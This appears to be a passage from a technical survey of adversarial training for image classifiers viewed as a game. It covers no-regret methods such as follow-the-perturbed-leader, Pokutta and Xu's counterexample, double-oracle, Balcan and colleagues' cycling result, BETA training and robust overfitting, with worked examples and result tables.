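Ben-Tal and colleagues' other algorithm, the dual-perturbation method, allows $\mathcal U$ to have any shape but requires each $f_i$ to be linear in the noise, $f_i(x,u)=g_i(x)\cdot u+h_i(x)$. It uses a no-regret rule called follow-the-perturbed-leader. A player who always takes the option with the best total so far can be led back and forth, as happened in the earlier example with two specialists and an all-rounder. Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds random amounts to the totals before choosing:

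$$u_i^t=\arg\max_{u\in\mathcal U}\Big(\sum_{s<t} g_i(x^s)+p_t\Big)\cdot u ,$$

where each coordinate of $p_t$ is a fresh random number between 0 and $1/\eta$. An attack oracle carries out the maximisation, and it may miss the maximum by up to $\epsilon$.

The linearity requirement still allows quadratic functions of $u$, because they are linear in a longer vector that contains the coordinates of $u$ and all their pairwise products. These longer vectors form a non-convex set, which the method permits. For quadratic programs with noise in a ball, the attack oracle then has to maximise a quadratic function over the ball, a well-studied problem with fast algorithms.

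Ben-Tal and colleagues state that, with high probability, the average decision violates no constraint by more than $4\epsilon$. The number of calls is of order $(DG+F)F/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $F$ bounds the size of the constraint functions and $D$ and $G$ are now measured in the $\ell_1$ norm.

### When the opponent sees the random choice

Pokutta and Xu (2017), in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*, showed that this guarantee does not hold. The regret bounds for follow-the-perturbed-leader and for drawing an option from Hedge's weights both require the opponent to commit before the draw. But in the dual-perturbation method, the solver computes $x^t$ from the noise just drawn, while the proof treats $x^t$ as if it did not depend on that noise.

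Pokutta and Xu call an opponent anticipatory if its choice can depend on the learner's random draw in the current round. A non-anticipatory opponent can use all earlier draws, but not the current one. A weak learner has low regret against every non-anticipatory opponent, and a strong learner has low regret against anticipatory ones too. A deterministic no-regret rule is a strong learner because it makes no random draw for an opponent to use. Hedge is a strong learner if it plays its weights as they are, but only a weak one if it draws a single option from them.

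The counterexample is two-dimensional. The decision $x$ lies in the triangle with corners (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, 0), and the noise $u$ lies in the triangle with corners (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, 1). The decision-maker wants to maximize the score $u\cdot x$ under the worst noise. The decision (0, 0) guarantees a score of 0. No decision guarantees more, because the scores under the noises (1, 1) and (−1, −1) always sum to 0.

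The attack oracle maximises or minimises a linear function, so follow-the-perturbed-leader always draws a corner of the noise triangle. The table lists the score of each corner decision under each draw.

| Noise drawn | Score of (0, 1) | Score of (−2, −1) | Score of (0, 0) | Solver returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | −3 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 3 | 0 | (−2, −1) |
| (2, 1) | 1 | −5 | 0 | (0, 1) |

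The solver never returns (0, 0), because one of the other corners always does better against the noise it is given. If it returns (−2, −1) in a fraction $s$ of the rounds and (0, 1) in the rest, the average decision is $(-2s,\,1-2s)$, which scores $1-4s$, $4s-1$ and $1-6s$ under the three corners of the noise triangle. The lowest of these scores is greatest at $s=1/5$, where it equals −1/5.

The solver scores at least 1 in every round, so the theorem would guarantee a worst-case score close to 1. The actual worst-case score is at most −1/5, however long the game lasts. The adversary's average regret is always at least 1.6 per round, because even at $s=1/5$ the solver's average score is 1.4, and some fixed noise would have reduced it to −0.2.

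Gradient steps avoid this failure. They are deterministic, so the noise gives the solver no information that could not be computed in advance. They also move the noise through the inside of the triangle. For example, at (0.3, −0.1), the decisions (0, 1) and (−2, −1) score −0.1 and −0.5, and the solver returns (0, 0).

Chen and colleagues' method is also safe, because the training oracle receives the adversary's weights and not a corruption drawn from them. In the example with two specialists and an all-rounder, an oracle that trained on only one drawn corruption each round would never return the all-rounder, and the mixture's worst loss would be at least 0.5 instead of 0.1.

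Chen and colleagues' hybrid method draws a separate corruption for each training image, which is harmless because the network is then trained against the whole distribution. Class focused online learning draws one class at a time, but it counts the errors of a network that was fixed before the draw.

### Two repairs

Pokutta and Xu propose two arrangements that restore the guarantee. In one, the adversary is a strong learner and the solver responds to the adversary's current choice, as in the dual-subgradient method. The worst-case value of the average decision is then within $R_u/T$ of the best possible, where $R_u$ is the adversary's total regret over $T$ rounds. If the solver is accurate only to within a factor $C$, the best value in the bound is multiplied by $C$.

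In the other arrangement, which needs only weak learners, both players run a no-regret rule and choose at the same time, using only earlier rounds. The error is $(R_x+R_u)/T$, the sum of both players' average regrets. Follow-the-perturbed-leader would work for both players in the triangle example. However, the decision-maker can no longer just call a solver on the current noise and has to control its own regret.

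If the output is an average of the decisions, the loss must be convex in the decision, but it need not be concave in the noise. For neural networks, the output can instead be the distribution over all the networks produced, provided, as usual, that the attacker acts before a network is drawn.

The same approach can combine a list with continuous sets. Suppose there are three types of attack, each with infinitely many perturbations. Pokutta and Xu show that the adversary can run one no-regret rule within each type and another, such as Hedge, over the types. Its total regret is at most the largest regret within any type plus the regret over the types.

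### No-regret play with non-convex losses

*Online Non-Convex Learning* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2019) proves that no deterministic rule has vanishing average regret for general non-convex losses. Suppose the learner picks a number between −1 and 1 in each round. The opponent works out the learner's choice and sets the loss to 0.5 at that point, falling to zero at a distance of 0.5 on either side. The learner therefore loses 0.5 per round. Each such loss is nonzero on at most half the interval, so some fixed number loses at most half as much on average.

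The same opponent defeats a randomised rule if it can see the current draw. So no rule that chooses single points is a strong learner for all such losses, and the fix that uses gradient steps cannot be applied. An adversary with non-convex losses must either hide its current perturbation until the classifier has committed to its move, or reveal its whole distribution over perturbations to the classifier.

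Follow-the-perturbed-leader still works against opponents who do not see the draw. Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan (2018), in *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle*, extended it to any bounded loss that does not change too quickly. In round $t$, the learner chooses

$$z_t\in\arg\min_{z}\Big(\sum_{s<t} f_s(z)-\sigma_t^\top z\Big),$$

where $f_s$ is the loss function from round $s$ and the coordinates of $\sigma_t$ are independent exponential random variables with mean $1/\eta$. An optimisation oracle finds the minimum.

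The proof bounds how much the noise worsens the learner's choices and how much those choices change when a new loss arrives. Adding noise reduces this change. In one dimension, let the interval have length $D$ and let each loss change by at most $G$ per unit of distance. Raising the noise $\sigma$ favours larger values of $z$, and an increase of $2G$ outweighs the effect of any one new loss. With noise $\sigma+2G$, the minimisers before and after the new loss are therefore both at least as large as either minimiser with noise $\sigma$.

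Because the minimisers cannot leave the interval, they can be far apart only for a limited range of $\sigma$. The expected distance between them is at most $2\eta GD$. The total regret is then at most

$$\frac D\eta+2\eta G^2DT,$$

which is $2\sqrt2\,GD\sqrt T$ for the best $\eta$.

In higher dimensions, Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the average regret after $T$ rounds falls only as $T^{-1/3}$. Suggala and Netrapalli improved this to $T^{-1/2}$, the best possible rate. Halving the bound then takes four times as many rounds instead of eight times as many.

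Suggala and Netrapalli's bound on average regret still grows with the dimension $d$. With an accurate oracle, it is of order $d^{3/2}DL/\sqrt T$, where $D$ is the largest range of any coordinate and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with each coordinate. For a linear score with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and pixel changes of up to 8/255, reaching an error of 0.05 takes about 4.6 million rounds, ignoring the constant that the bound leaves out. This is no better than Hedge's 2.7 million rounds on the three-level list, but the adversary no longer has to store the list.

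If both players use the rule, a pair drawn at random from the rounds they played is an approximate equilibrium in expectation. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that finding a mixed-strategy equilibrium of a non-convex zero-sum game is roughly as hard as finding best responses in it.

Suggala and Netrapalli (2020), in *Follow the Perturbed Leader*, made the computation easier to run in parallel. Their version needs about $\sqrt T$ rounds of $\sqrt T$ simultaneous oracle calls to reach an error of order $1/\sqrt T$. For example, 10,000 calls would be split into 100 rounds of 100. It also uses a guess of the next loss, which reduces regret when the losses are predictable.

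For convex losses, the learner can average the points from many independent draws. As the number of draws grows, the average approaches a deterministic choice, so an opponent gains less from seeing it.

### Why the oracle needs extra structure

An oracle that finds the best option on past data is not enough, in general, for efficient online learning. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, consider a learner with $N$ options and an oracle that finds the best of them in constant time. They prove that achieving low regret still takes time of order $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors, and give an algorithm that matches this bound. Without the oracle, it takes time of order $N$.

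By contrast, if the data come from a fixed distribution, the same oracle lets the learner succeed in time of order $\ln N$. With $10^{12}$ options, $\sqrt N$ is a million and $\ln N$ is about 28. For the $10^{1466}$ pixel changes, even a running time of order $\sqrt N$ is infeasible.

Agarwal and colleagues avoid this bound by giving the oracle a slightly different task. They place the $N$ options at the corners of a cube with about $\log_2 N$ dimensions, so $10^{12}$ options need only 40 dimensions. The learner can then add a random linear function of the 40 coordinates to the total loss, which perturbs all the options at once using only 40 random numbers. Hazan and Koren's oracle does not allow this extra term.

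In comments on Hazan and Koren, Oded Goldreich notes that their lower bound counts the total length of the data passed to the oracle. It is unclear whether a similar bound holds for the number of calls.

### PGD and stochastic gradient descent are not these oracles

Suggala and Netrapalli's theorem requires the oracle to come close to the global optimum, and the tolerance shrinks as the game gets longer. Ignoring factors that depend on the dimension, the total past loss of the oracle's solution may exceed the minimum by about $1/\sqrt T$. In a game of 10,000 rounds, that is 0.01 on a sum of up to 10,000 losses, or one millionth per loss. An oracle with a fixed error of 0.001 in the average loss could be off by 10 in the total, which is too much for the bound to guarantee anything.

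PGD has no such guarantee because it can stop at a local maximum. It also attacks only the current network, while follow-the-perturbed-leader needs the perturbation that maximizes the total loss across all past networks plus a random linear term. One could run PGD on that sum, but each step would need gradients from all the stored networks, and the search would still be local.

Stochastic gradient descent similarly falls short of the oracle. In standard adversarial training, it takes one step on the latest attacked images, whereas the oracle would have to find a nearly optimal network for all the attacked images since training began, with a random linear term in the network's parameters added to the objective. *Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics* (2023), which applies the rule to decision-making in uncertain environments, also assumes such an oracle.

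Suggala and Netrapalli defend the assumption by observing that stochastic gradient descent seems to find nearly global optima even for deep networks. This is easy to confirm when the training loss is close to zero, since cross-entropy cannot be negative, but not when the loss on attacked images stays well above zero.

Chen and colleagues' reduction tolerates poor training better, because its factor $\alpha$ applies to each round separately and does not have to improve as the game gets longer. But it still needs an adversary with low regret, and for pixel changes to a neural network's input, none of these methods provides a practical adversary with provably low regret.

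### Growing the lists by best responses

The double-oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, avoids regret altogether. It starts with a short list of options for each player and adds to the lists as follows:

1. Find an equilibrium of the small game in which both players may use only their listed options. A linear program can do this.
2. Ask each player's oracle for a best response, chosen from all possible options, to the opponent's equilibrium mixture.
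3. Add each response that improves on the value of the small game to that player's list. Stop if neither does.

If the oracles are exact, the mixtures at which the method stops are an equilibrium of the full game, because neither player has a better option in that game. In Pokutta and Xu's example with triangles, the method finds the answer that the dual-perturbation method misses. The run in the table starts from the decision (0, 1) and the noise (1, 1).

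| Round | Decisions listed | Noise listed | Value of the small game | Oracles add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | Noise (−1, −1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | −1 | Decision (−2, −1) |
| 3 | (0, 1), (−2, −1) | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | Noise (2, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 1), (−2, −1) | All three corners | −0.2 | Decision (0, 0) |
| 5 | All three corners | All three corners | 0 | Nothing |

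In round 4, the best mixture of the two listed decisions scores −0.2, which is also the limit in the counterexample. The adversary's equilibrium mixture gives weight 0.6 to (−1, −1) and 0.4 to (2, 1), so its average is (0.2, −0.2). Against this average, (0, 0) scores 0 and the two listed decisions each score −0.2. The oracle finds (0, 0) because it responds to the mixture rather than to a single draw from it.

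To apply this to a classifier, the trainer would keep a list of networks and a list of altered copies of the training set. The attack oracle would look for the change to each image that most increases that image's average loss over the current mixture of networks. The training oracle would fit a new network to a weighted mix of the stored copies. An altered copy of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is only about 150 megabytes, so training the networks would take most of the resources.

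Exact oracles also show, in every round, how close the method is to solving the full game. The loss of the network mixture under the best attack is an upper bound on the game's value, and the loss of the best network against the current attack mixture is a lower bound. However, there is no general bound like Hedge's on the number of rounds. In a finite game the method must eventually stop, but it may have to list nearly every option first. In an infinite game it may never reach an exact solution.

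With neural networks, the oracles are again PGD and stochastic gradient descent, so the stopping test is unreliable. If PGD misses a damaging perturbation and training fails to find a better network, the method stops at a pair of mixtures that is not an equilibrium.

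## Does alternating between attack and retraining settle down?

Standard adversarial training stores no past networks or attacks, and each PGD attack targets only the current network. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established this procedure. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, PGD took seven steps of 2/255 from a random start, changing each pixel by at most 8/255, and the network then took one gradient step on the altered images. The paper's wide network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step attack.

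One can also retrain the network fully against each attack before computing the next. In game theory, this is called alternating best response, because each player makes its best reply to the other's latest move. The two versions can behave very differently.

Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, tried full retraining on MNIST. Their attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full allowed size. Changes of 0.3, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, raised an undefended network's error rate from 2.6% to 98.3%. Retraining on an equal mix of clean and attacked images brought the error on those attacks down to 1.5%, but a new attack on the retrained network succeeded. Hamm and Mehra repeated the attack and retraining for 80 rounds. Each network resisted the attack it had just trained on, but not necessarily earlier or later ones. By round 80, the network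 was moderately robust to other attacks too.

### A linear game that never settles

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that alternating best response can go on forever even with a linear classifier. In their game, the label $y$ is −1 or 1, and feature $x_i$ has mean $y\mu_i$. The features are independent once the label is known. The classifier predicts the sign of $w^\top x$, and the attacker may change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. The classifier minimises, and the attacker maximises,

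$$\mathbb E\big[\max\big(0,\,1-y\,w^\top(x+\delta)\big)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is the hinge loss, which is zero only when the classifier is right by a margin of at least 1. The second penalises large weights.

A feature is robust if $|\mu_i|>\varepsilon$ and non-robust otherwise. The attacker's best response pushes every feature by $\varepsilon$ against its weight, so $\delta_i=-y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.02$ and a non-robust feature has $\mu_i=0.01$ and a positive weight. For images with label 1, the attack moves the feature's mean from 0.01 to −0.01. The mean now has the opposite sign from the label, so the retrained classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The next attack moves the mean from its original 0.01 to 0.03, which makes a positive weight best again.

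The general theorem states that a positive weight on a non-robust feature is followed by a weight of zero or less, and a negative weight by one of zero or more. This alone does not rule out convergence, because the weights could shrink towards zero as they alternate. Balcan and colleagues therefore consider data with one robust feature, which equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise, and $d$ non-robust features with means $\mu_j$ between 0 and $\varepsilon$. They prove that the weights do not converge under these conditions:

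- $\varepsilon>2\mu_j$ for every non-robust feature.
- The variances of the non-robust features are bounded.
- The number of non-robust features and the penalty $\lambda$ are large enough.

Under the first condition, an attack on a positive weight leaves the feature with a mean of size $\varepsilon-\mu_j$, which is larger than $\mu_j$. The reversed feature is then a stronger signal than the original one. Having many such features makes it worthwhile for the classifier to rely on them instead of the single robust one. A simplified version of the theorem makes this precise. Let $\sigma\ge1$ be an upper limit on the features' standard deviations and $\mu'$ the vector of non-robust means. Non-robust features keep a guaranteed share of the squared weight in every round if

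$$p<1-\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma}{\|\mu'\|_2}+\frac{\lambda}{2\|\mu'\|_2^2}\right)-\frac{\sigma}{2}\sqrt{\frac2\lambda}.$$

For example, with $\sigma=1$, $\lambda=50$ and 12,500 non-robust features of mean 0.1, this allows any $p$ up to about 0.75. Balcan and colleagues also show that the length of the whole weight vector stays above a fixed value. Because the non-robust weights change sign, each round's change in the weights is at least as large as the non-robust weights, so it never shrinks to zero.

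### The equilibrium that alternation misses

The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. The attacker moves each robust feature by the full $\varepsilon$, but moves each non-robust feature only by $\mu_j$, which gives it a mean of zero in both classes. The non-robust feature then carries no information about the class, so its best weight is zero, and the attacker gains nothing by changing it differently. Moving it by the full $\varepsilon$ would instead reverse its correlation with the label, which the next classifier could exploit.

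Every equilibrium has the same classifier. Write $U(\delta,w)$ for the loss, and suppose that $(\delta,w)$ and $(\delta',w')$ are both equilibria. Since neither player can gain by changing alone,

$$U(\delta',w)\le U(\delta,w)\le U(\delta,w')\le U(\delta',w')\le U(\delta',w).$$

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all these losses are equal. Because of the penalty on large weights, only one weight vector minimises the loss against $\delta$, so $w=w'$. This classifier puts no weight on non-robust features. Other versions of the game have no pure equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues showed this in 2020 for an attacker who leaves an image alone when the attack would not change the prediction.

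The trainer can find the equilibrium classifier directly by substituting the formula for the worst attack into the loss:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb E\big[\max\big(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)\big]+\frac\lambda2\|w\|_2^2 .$$

Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training. The problem is convex, and the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ penalizes the classifier's weight on every feature that the attacker could exploit.

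### What happened in the experiments

Balcan and colleagues first generated data with one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time and 2,000 non-robust features with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01. They limited the attacker to perturbations of at most 0.02. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while optimal adversarial training achieved 70% on both.

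These numbers make sense because the average of 2,000 such features has a standard deviation of only about 0.0002. A classifier that relies on this average is almost always right, but it becomes almost always wrong when the attacker lowers every feature by 0.02. The experiment does not meet the stated conditions of the simplified theorem, since $\varepsilon$ equals $2\mu_j$ and the upper limit on $p$ is negative. The failure can therefore also occur in cases that this version of the theorem does not cover.

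The second experiment trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Each attack could change a pixel by up to 64/255, and five gradient steps of retraining followed. By round 10, alternating training reached a robust accuracy of about 20%, compared with about 80% for optimal adversarial training. Its weights also changed almost three times as much from round to round. With a limit of 96/255, robust accuracy was 0% for alternating training and about 50% for optimal adversarial training.

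The number of gradient steps per attack made a large difference. With one step, the two methods were about equally robust. With two steps, alternating training lost about 10 percentage points of robust accuracy, and with three it lost almost 20. Balcan and colleagues call the result for one step surprising, but it follows from the formulas. If the attack stays fixed at $-y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, the gradient of the hinge loss wherever that loss is positive is

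$$-y\,(x+\delta)=-y\,x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w),$$

which is also the gradient in optimal adversarial training, except where a weight is exactly zero. The first step after each attack therefore lowers the true robust loss. Later steps respond to an attack that the attacker would no longer choose.

### Regret and possible remedies

If a classifier is retrained against only the latest attack, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In a simple example, a single non-robust feature has $\mu=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, its weight is between −1 and 1, and the loss is minus the weight times the attacked mean. When the weight is 1, the attack moves the mean to −0.01 and the loss is 0.01. Retraining then sets the weight to −1, the next attack moves the mean to 0.03, and the loss is 0.03. Retraining sets the weight back to 1, and the cycle repeats. The average loss is 0.02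 per round, but a constant weight of 1 would have had an average loss of −0.01 against the same attacks. The regret is 0.03 per round, or 30 after 1,000 rounds, so the guarantee for low-regret play does not apply.

One remedy is to train on all past attacks together. This is the follow-the-leader rule, which *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes as the one-player version of fictitious play. It works in Balcan and colleagues' game because the penalty on large weights gives the total loss a curvature of at least $\lambda t$ after $t$ attacks. If the loss changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance, one more attack can move the best weights by at most $G/(\lambda t)$. Summing over $T$ attacks gives a total regret of at most $(G^2/\lambda)(1+\ln T)$. The average of the weights then approaches the equilibrium classifier.

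Without such curvature, following the leader can fail. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) illustrates how losses that alternate between two options can make it pick the wrong one in nearly every round. Neural networks have no guaranteed curvature, so averaging over past attacks is only a heuristic for them.

*Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) applies the heuristic to attackers who must use the same perturbation on every image. Each new classifier trains on all the attacked datasets so far, and each new perturbation targets all the classifiers so far. The full method requires storing every network, so the paper approximates the mixture of networks instead.

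Another remedy is to take only one small training step per attack. In the linear game, this is gradient descent on a convex function, which converges if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. The trainer could also solve the attacker's problem exactly and include the solution in the loss, as optimal adversarial training does, but nobody has a formula for the worst attack on a deep network. Hamm and Mehra approximated this approach by penalizing how strongly the loss depends on the input, which accounts for how an FGSM-style attack will change when the network changes. The resulting network was more robust to attacks aimed at it than the one from round 80 of full retraining.

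### How much carries over to deep networks

Balcan and colleagues' theorem assumes that both players find exact best responses. Standard adversarial training of deep networks instead updates the network with one gradient step after each attack, so the theorem does not show that it cycles. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that PGD usually finds about as high a loss as a gradient-based attack can, although a rare and much worse perturbation could still exist.

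Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem to justify taking the gradient at the attacked image. According to the version in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), if the loss is convex in the parameters, the gradient at any worst attack is a subgradient of the robust loss, meaning a valid slope for a function that may have corners. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem's assumptions do not hold for their networks, which are not smooth everywhere, and that PGD finds the worst attack only approximately.

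In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) found that even with an exactly optimal attack, following the gradient can raise the robust loss, however small the step. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, several attacks may be equally damaging, and a step that protects against one may make another worse.

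Suppose a network has two parameters $a$ and $b$, both zero, and two attacks cause losses of $1+a+0.5b$ and $1-a+0.5b$. Training against only the first attack with step size $h$ moves the parameters to $(-h,-0.5h)$. The first loss falls to $1-1.25h$, but the second rises to $1+0.75h$, so the robust loss, which is the larger of the two, goes up. Averaging the two gradients would have lowered both losses. Training can still make progress over several rounds, because PGD finds the second attack next, and the two steps together bring both losses down to $1-0.5h$.

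Danskin's Descent Direction, a method by Latorre and colleagues, combines the gradients from several attacks on each image. Compared with using PGD's gradient on CIFAR-10, it improved robustness faster early in training and was more stable. However, standard PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two very common components. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain this.

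More recent theory has not settled the question. Feng and colleagues study games in which both players use Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. They prove that play always diverges, whatever Adam's settings, when the loss is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed. They also find that in typical zero-sum games, giving less weight to past gradients helps play converge near an equilibrium, the opposite of what helps in ordinary minimisation. They tested this on image generators, not on adversarially trained classifiers, where PGD normally restarts for each batch. Zhao's list of open problems in the field includes when adversarial games converge and when they cycle.

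### Should the attacker maximise the loss or the errors?

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to the zero-sum formulation itself. Training aims to limit errors, but an error count has no useful gradient, so both players use cross-entropy as a surrogate. This is sound for the classifier because cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it limits the error too. But an attacker who raises that bound does not necessarily cause an error.

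Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. With the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and every other class at most 0.10. Its answer is still right, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. With the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and a wrong class gets 0.51. The answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error.

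Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker maximise a margin instead. Let $f_j$ be the network's score for class $j$ before conversion to a probability, let $y$ be the correct class, and define $M_j=f_j-f_y$ for every wrong class $j$. If the largest $M_j over all wrong classes and allowed perturbations is positive, the corresponding perturbation causes an error; otherwise, no allowed perturbation does. The classifier still minimises cross-entropy on the attacked images, so the players have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum.

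The objection has a limited reach when there are few classes. Cross-entropy equals $\ln\big(1+\sum_j e^{M_j}\big)$, so for $K$ classes with largest margin $M$,

$$\ln\big(1+e^{M}\big)\ \le\ \text{cross-entropy}\ \le\ \ln\big(1+(K-1)e^{M}\big).$$

The perturbation with the highest cross-entropy therefore has a margin within $\ln(K-1)$ of the highest possible. With two classes the difference is zero, and both attackers choose the same perturbation. With ten classes it is at most 2.2, so an exact cross-entropy attacker can miss an error only on images where the highest possible margin is positive but less than 2.2. When the classifier is correct, the cross-entropy is at most $\ln K$, or 2.30 for ten classes, so the surrogate can become arbitrarily large without any error, as Robey and colleagues warn, only if the number of classes grows.

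### BETA and its results

The Best Targeted Attack (BETA) searches for the largest margin one class at a time:

1. For each wrong class $j$, take repeated gradient steps on a separate perturbation to raise $M_j$, projecting back into the perturbation set after each step.
2. Keep the perturbation with the largest margin.

BETA adversarial training (BETA-AT) then takes a gradient step on the network's cross-entropy at that perturbation. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, so BETA needs nine times as many gradient computations as PGD with the same number of steps.

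On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, BETA's estimates of robust accuracy differed from AutoAttack's by only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, although BETA used just 30 steps from one starting point. A targeted version of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, did as well or slightly better with the same number of steps. This suggests that targeting individual classes helps BETA more than any of its other features.

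Robey and colleagues compared training methods by testing ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under five attacks. An attack can miss harmful perturbations, so it may overestimate a network's robust accuracy but can't underestimate it. The lowest of the five accuracies is therefore the most informative estimate. The table gives it in percent for the checkpoint that did best on held-out images and for the last checkpoint. TRADES and MART are variants of standard adversarial training with modified losses.

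| Training method | Attack gradients per image | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Lowest robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Lowest robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 83.7 | 43.6 | 39.5 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 10 | 81.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 |
| MART, 10 steps | 10 | 78.8 | 44.8 | 41.1 |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 45 | 87.0 | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 90 | 85.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
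| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 180 | 82.1 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

If the trainer keeps the best checkpoint, BETA-AT has little advantage in robustness. With ten steps it is 0.7 points ahead of PGD and 0.5 behind MART, although its clean accuracy is higher than that of either. The main difference is at the end of training, when the PGD network has lost about four points and the BETA-AT network almost nothing. Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), presents the same formulation and comparisons. For two-class problems, Mianjy and Arora (2024) gave the attacker a "reflected" cross-entropy and obtained convergence guarantees.

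### Two explanations of robust overfitting

The decline of the PGD network is an example of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images. Robey and colleagues attribute it to the attacker's surrogate loss. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, attribute it to the learning rate (the size of the network's gradient steps), which practitioners usually cut sharply partway through training.

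In Wang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stayed roughly level when the learning rate was constant. Overfitting began as soon as they cut the learning rate, and larger cuts made the overfitting worse. They also saved attacked training images that had fooled the network at epoch 60 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). With a constant learning rate, later versions of the network still classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly. After a cut, they classified most of them correctly, but robustness on test images fell.

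Wang and colleagues conclude that smaller steps let the network memorise non-robust features. Suppose an attack makes a training image of a cat look like a dog to the network. If the network memorises the altered image as a cat, it learns to associate some dog-like features with cats. An attacker can then more easily make it mistake a test image of a dog for a cat. If this explanation is right, the more often the network mistakes cats for dogs in training before the step size is cut, the more often it should mistake dogs for cats in testing afterwards. They found this correlation across pairs of classes after a cut, and almost none without one.

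The surrogate loss cannot be the whole explanation, because the PGD attacker maximises cross-entropy both before and after the learning rate falls. BETA-AT's stability is also consistent with Wang and colleagues' account. They found that a stronger attacker reduces overfitting, and BETA searches much more thoroughly than ten-step PGD. Robey and colleagues did not compare BETA-AT with PGD training that used the same number of attack gradients. That comparison would help separate the two explanations.

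Wang and colleagues' remedy, ReBalanced Adversarial Training, keeps the zero-sum objective but restrains the network after the learning rate cut or strengthens the attack. Networks trained this way showed almost no robust overfitting, even after 500 epochs. Regret bounds do not address robust overfitting because they concern losses on the training images, where the network was still improving.

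## What has been proved about adversarial training of neural networks?

Regret bounds can show that adversarial training lowers the robust loss on training images. In this argument, the classifier follows a no-regret rule and the attacker responds with the worst perturbation of each image for the current network, which is the same order of moves as in standard adversarial training. The roles are reversed in Chen and colleagues' method, where the attacker runs Hedge and the classifier responds with a nearly optimal network.

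### A no-regret learner against a best-responding attacker

Let $\theta_t$ be the learner's network in round $t$, and let $\delta_{t,j}$ be the change the attacker makes to image $j$ in reply. The loss of any network $\theta$ on that round's attacked images is

$$\ell_t(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \ell\big(f_\theta(x_j+\delta_{t,j}),y_j\big).$$

Write $L_{\text{rob}}(\theta)$ for the robust loss. The attacker chose the changes to be the worst for $\theta_t$, so $\ell_t(\theta_t)=L_{\text{rob}}(\theta_t)$. For any other network, an attack aimed at $\theta_t$ does at most as much harm as the worst attack, so $\ell_t(\theta)\le L_{\text{rob}}(\theta)$. If $R_T$ is the learner's regret, then

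$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L_{\text{rob}}(\theta_t)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\ell_t(\theta_t)=\min_\theta\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\ell_t(\theta)+\frac{R_T}{T}\ \le\ \min_\theta L_{\text{rob}}(\theta)+\frac{R_T}{T}.$$

The average robust loss of the $T$ networks from the run is within $R_T/T$ of the lowest possible, so at least one network's robust loss is too. The trainer can identify that network because the attacker has already computed every network's robust loss. Since no network can have a robust loss below the lowest possible, at least half of them are within $2R_T/T$ of it.

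Chen and colleagues' theorem guarantees robustness only for the mixture of networks. Here a single network is enough, because each network's loss is already its worst-case loss.

However, low regret is harder to achieve because the attacker sees the network before replying, so the learner cannot protect itself by drawing a network at random. In the earlier example with models A, B and C, whose worst losses are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, a learner who must pick one model loses at least 0.6 every round. The losses of A and B add up to 1 in each round, so one of them would have averaged at most 0.5. The regret is therefore at least 0.1 per round, whatever rule the learner uses.

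### Where convexity enters

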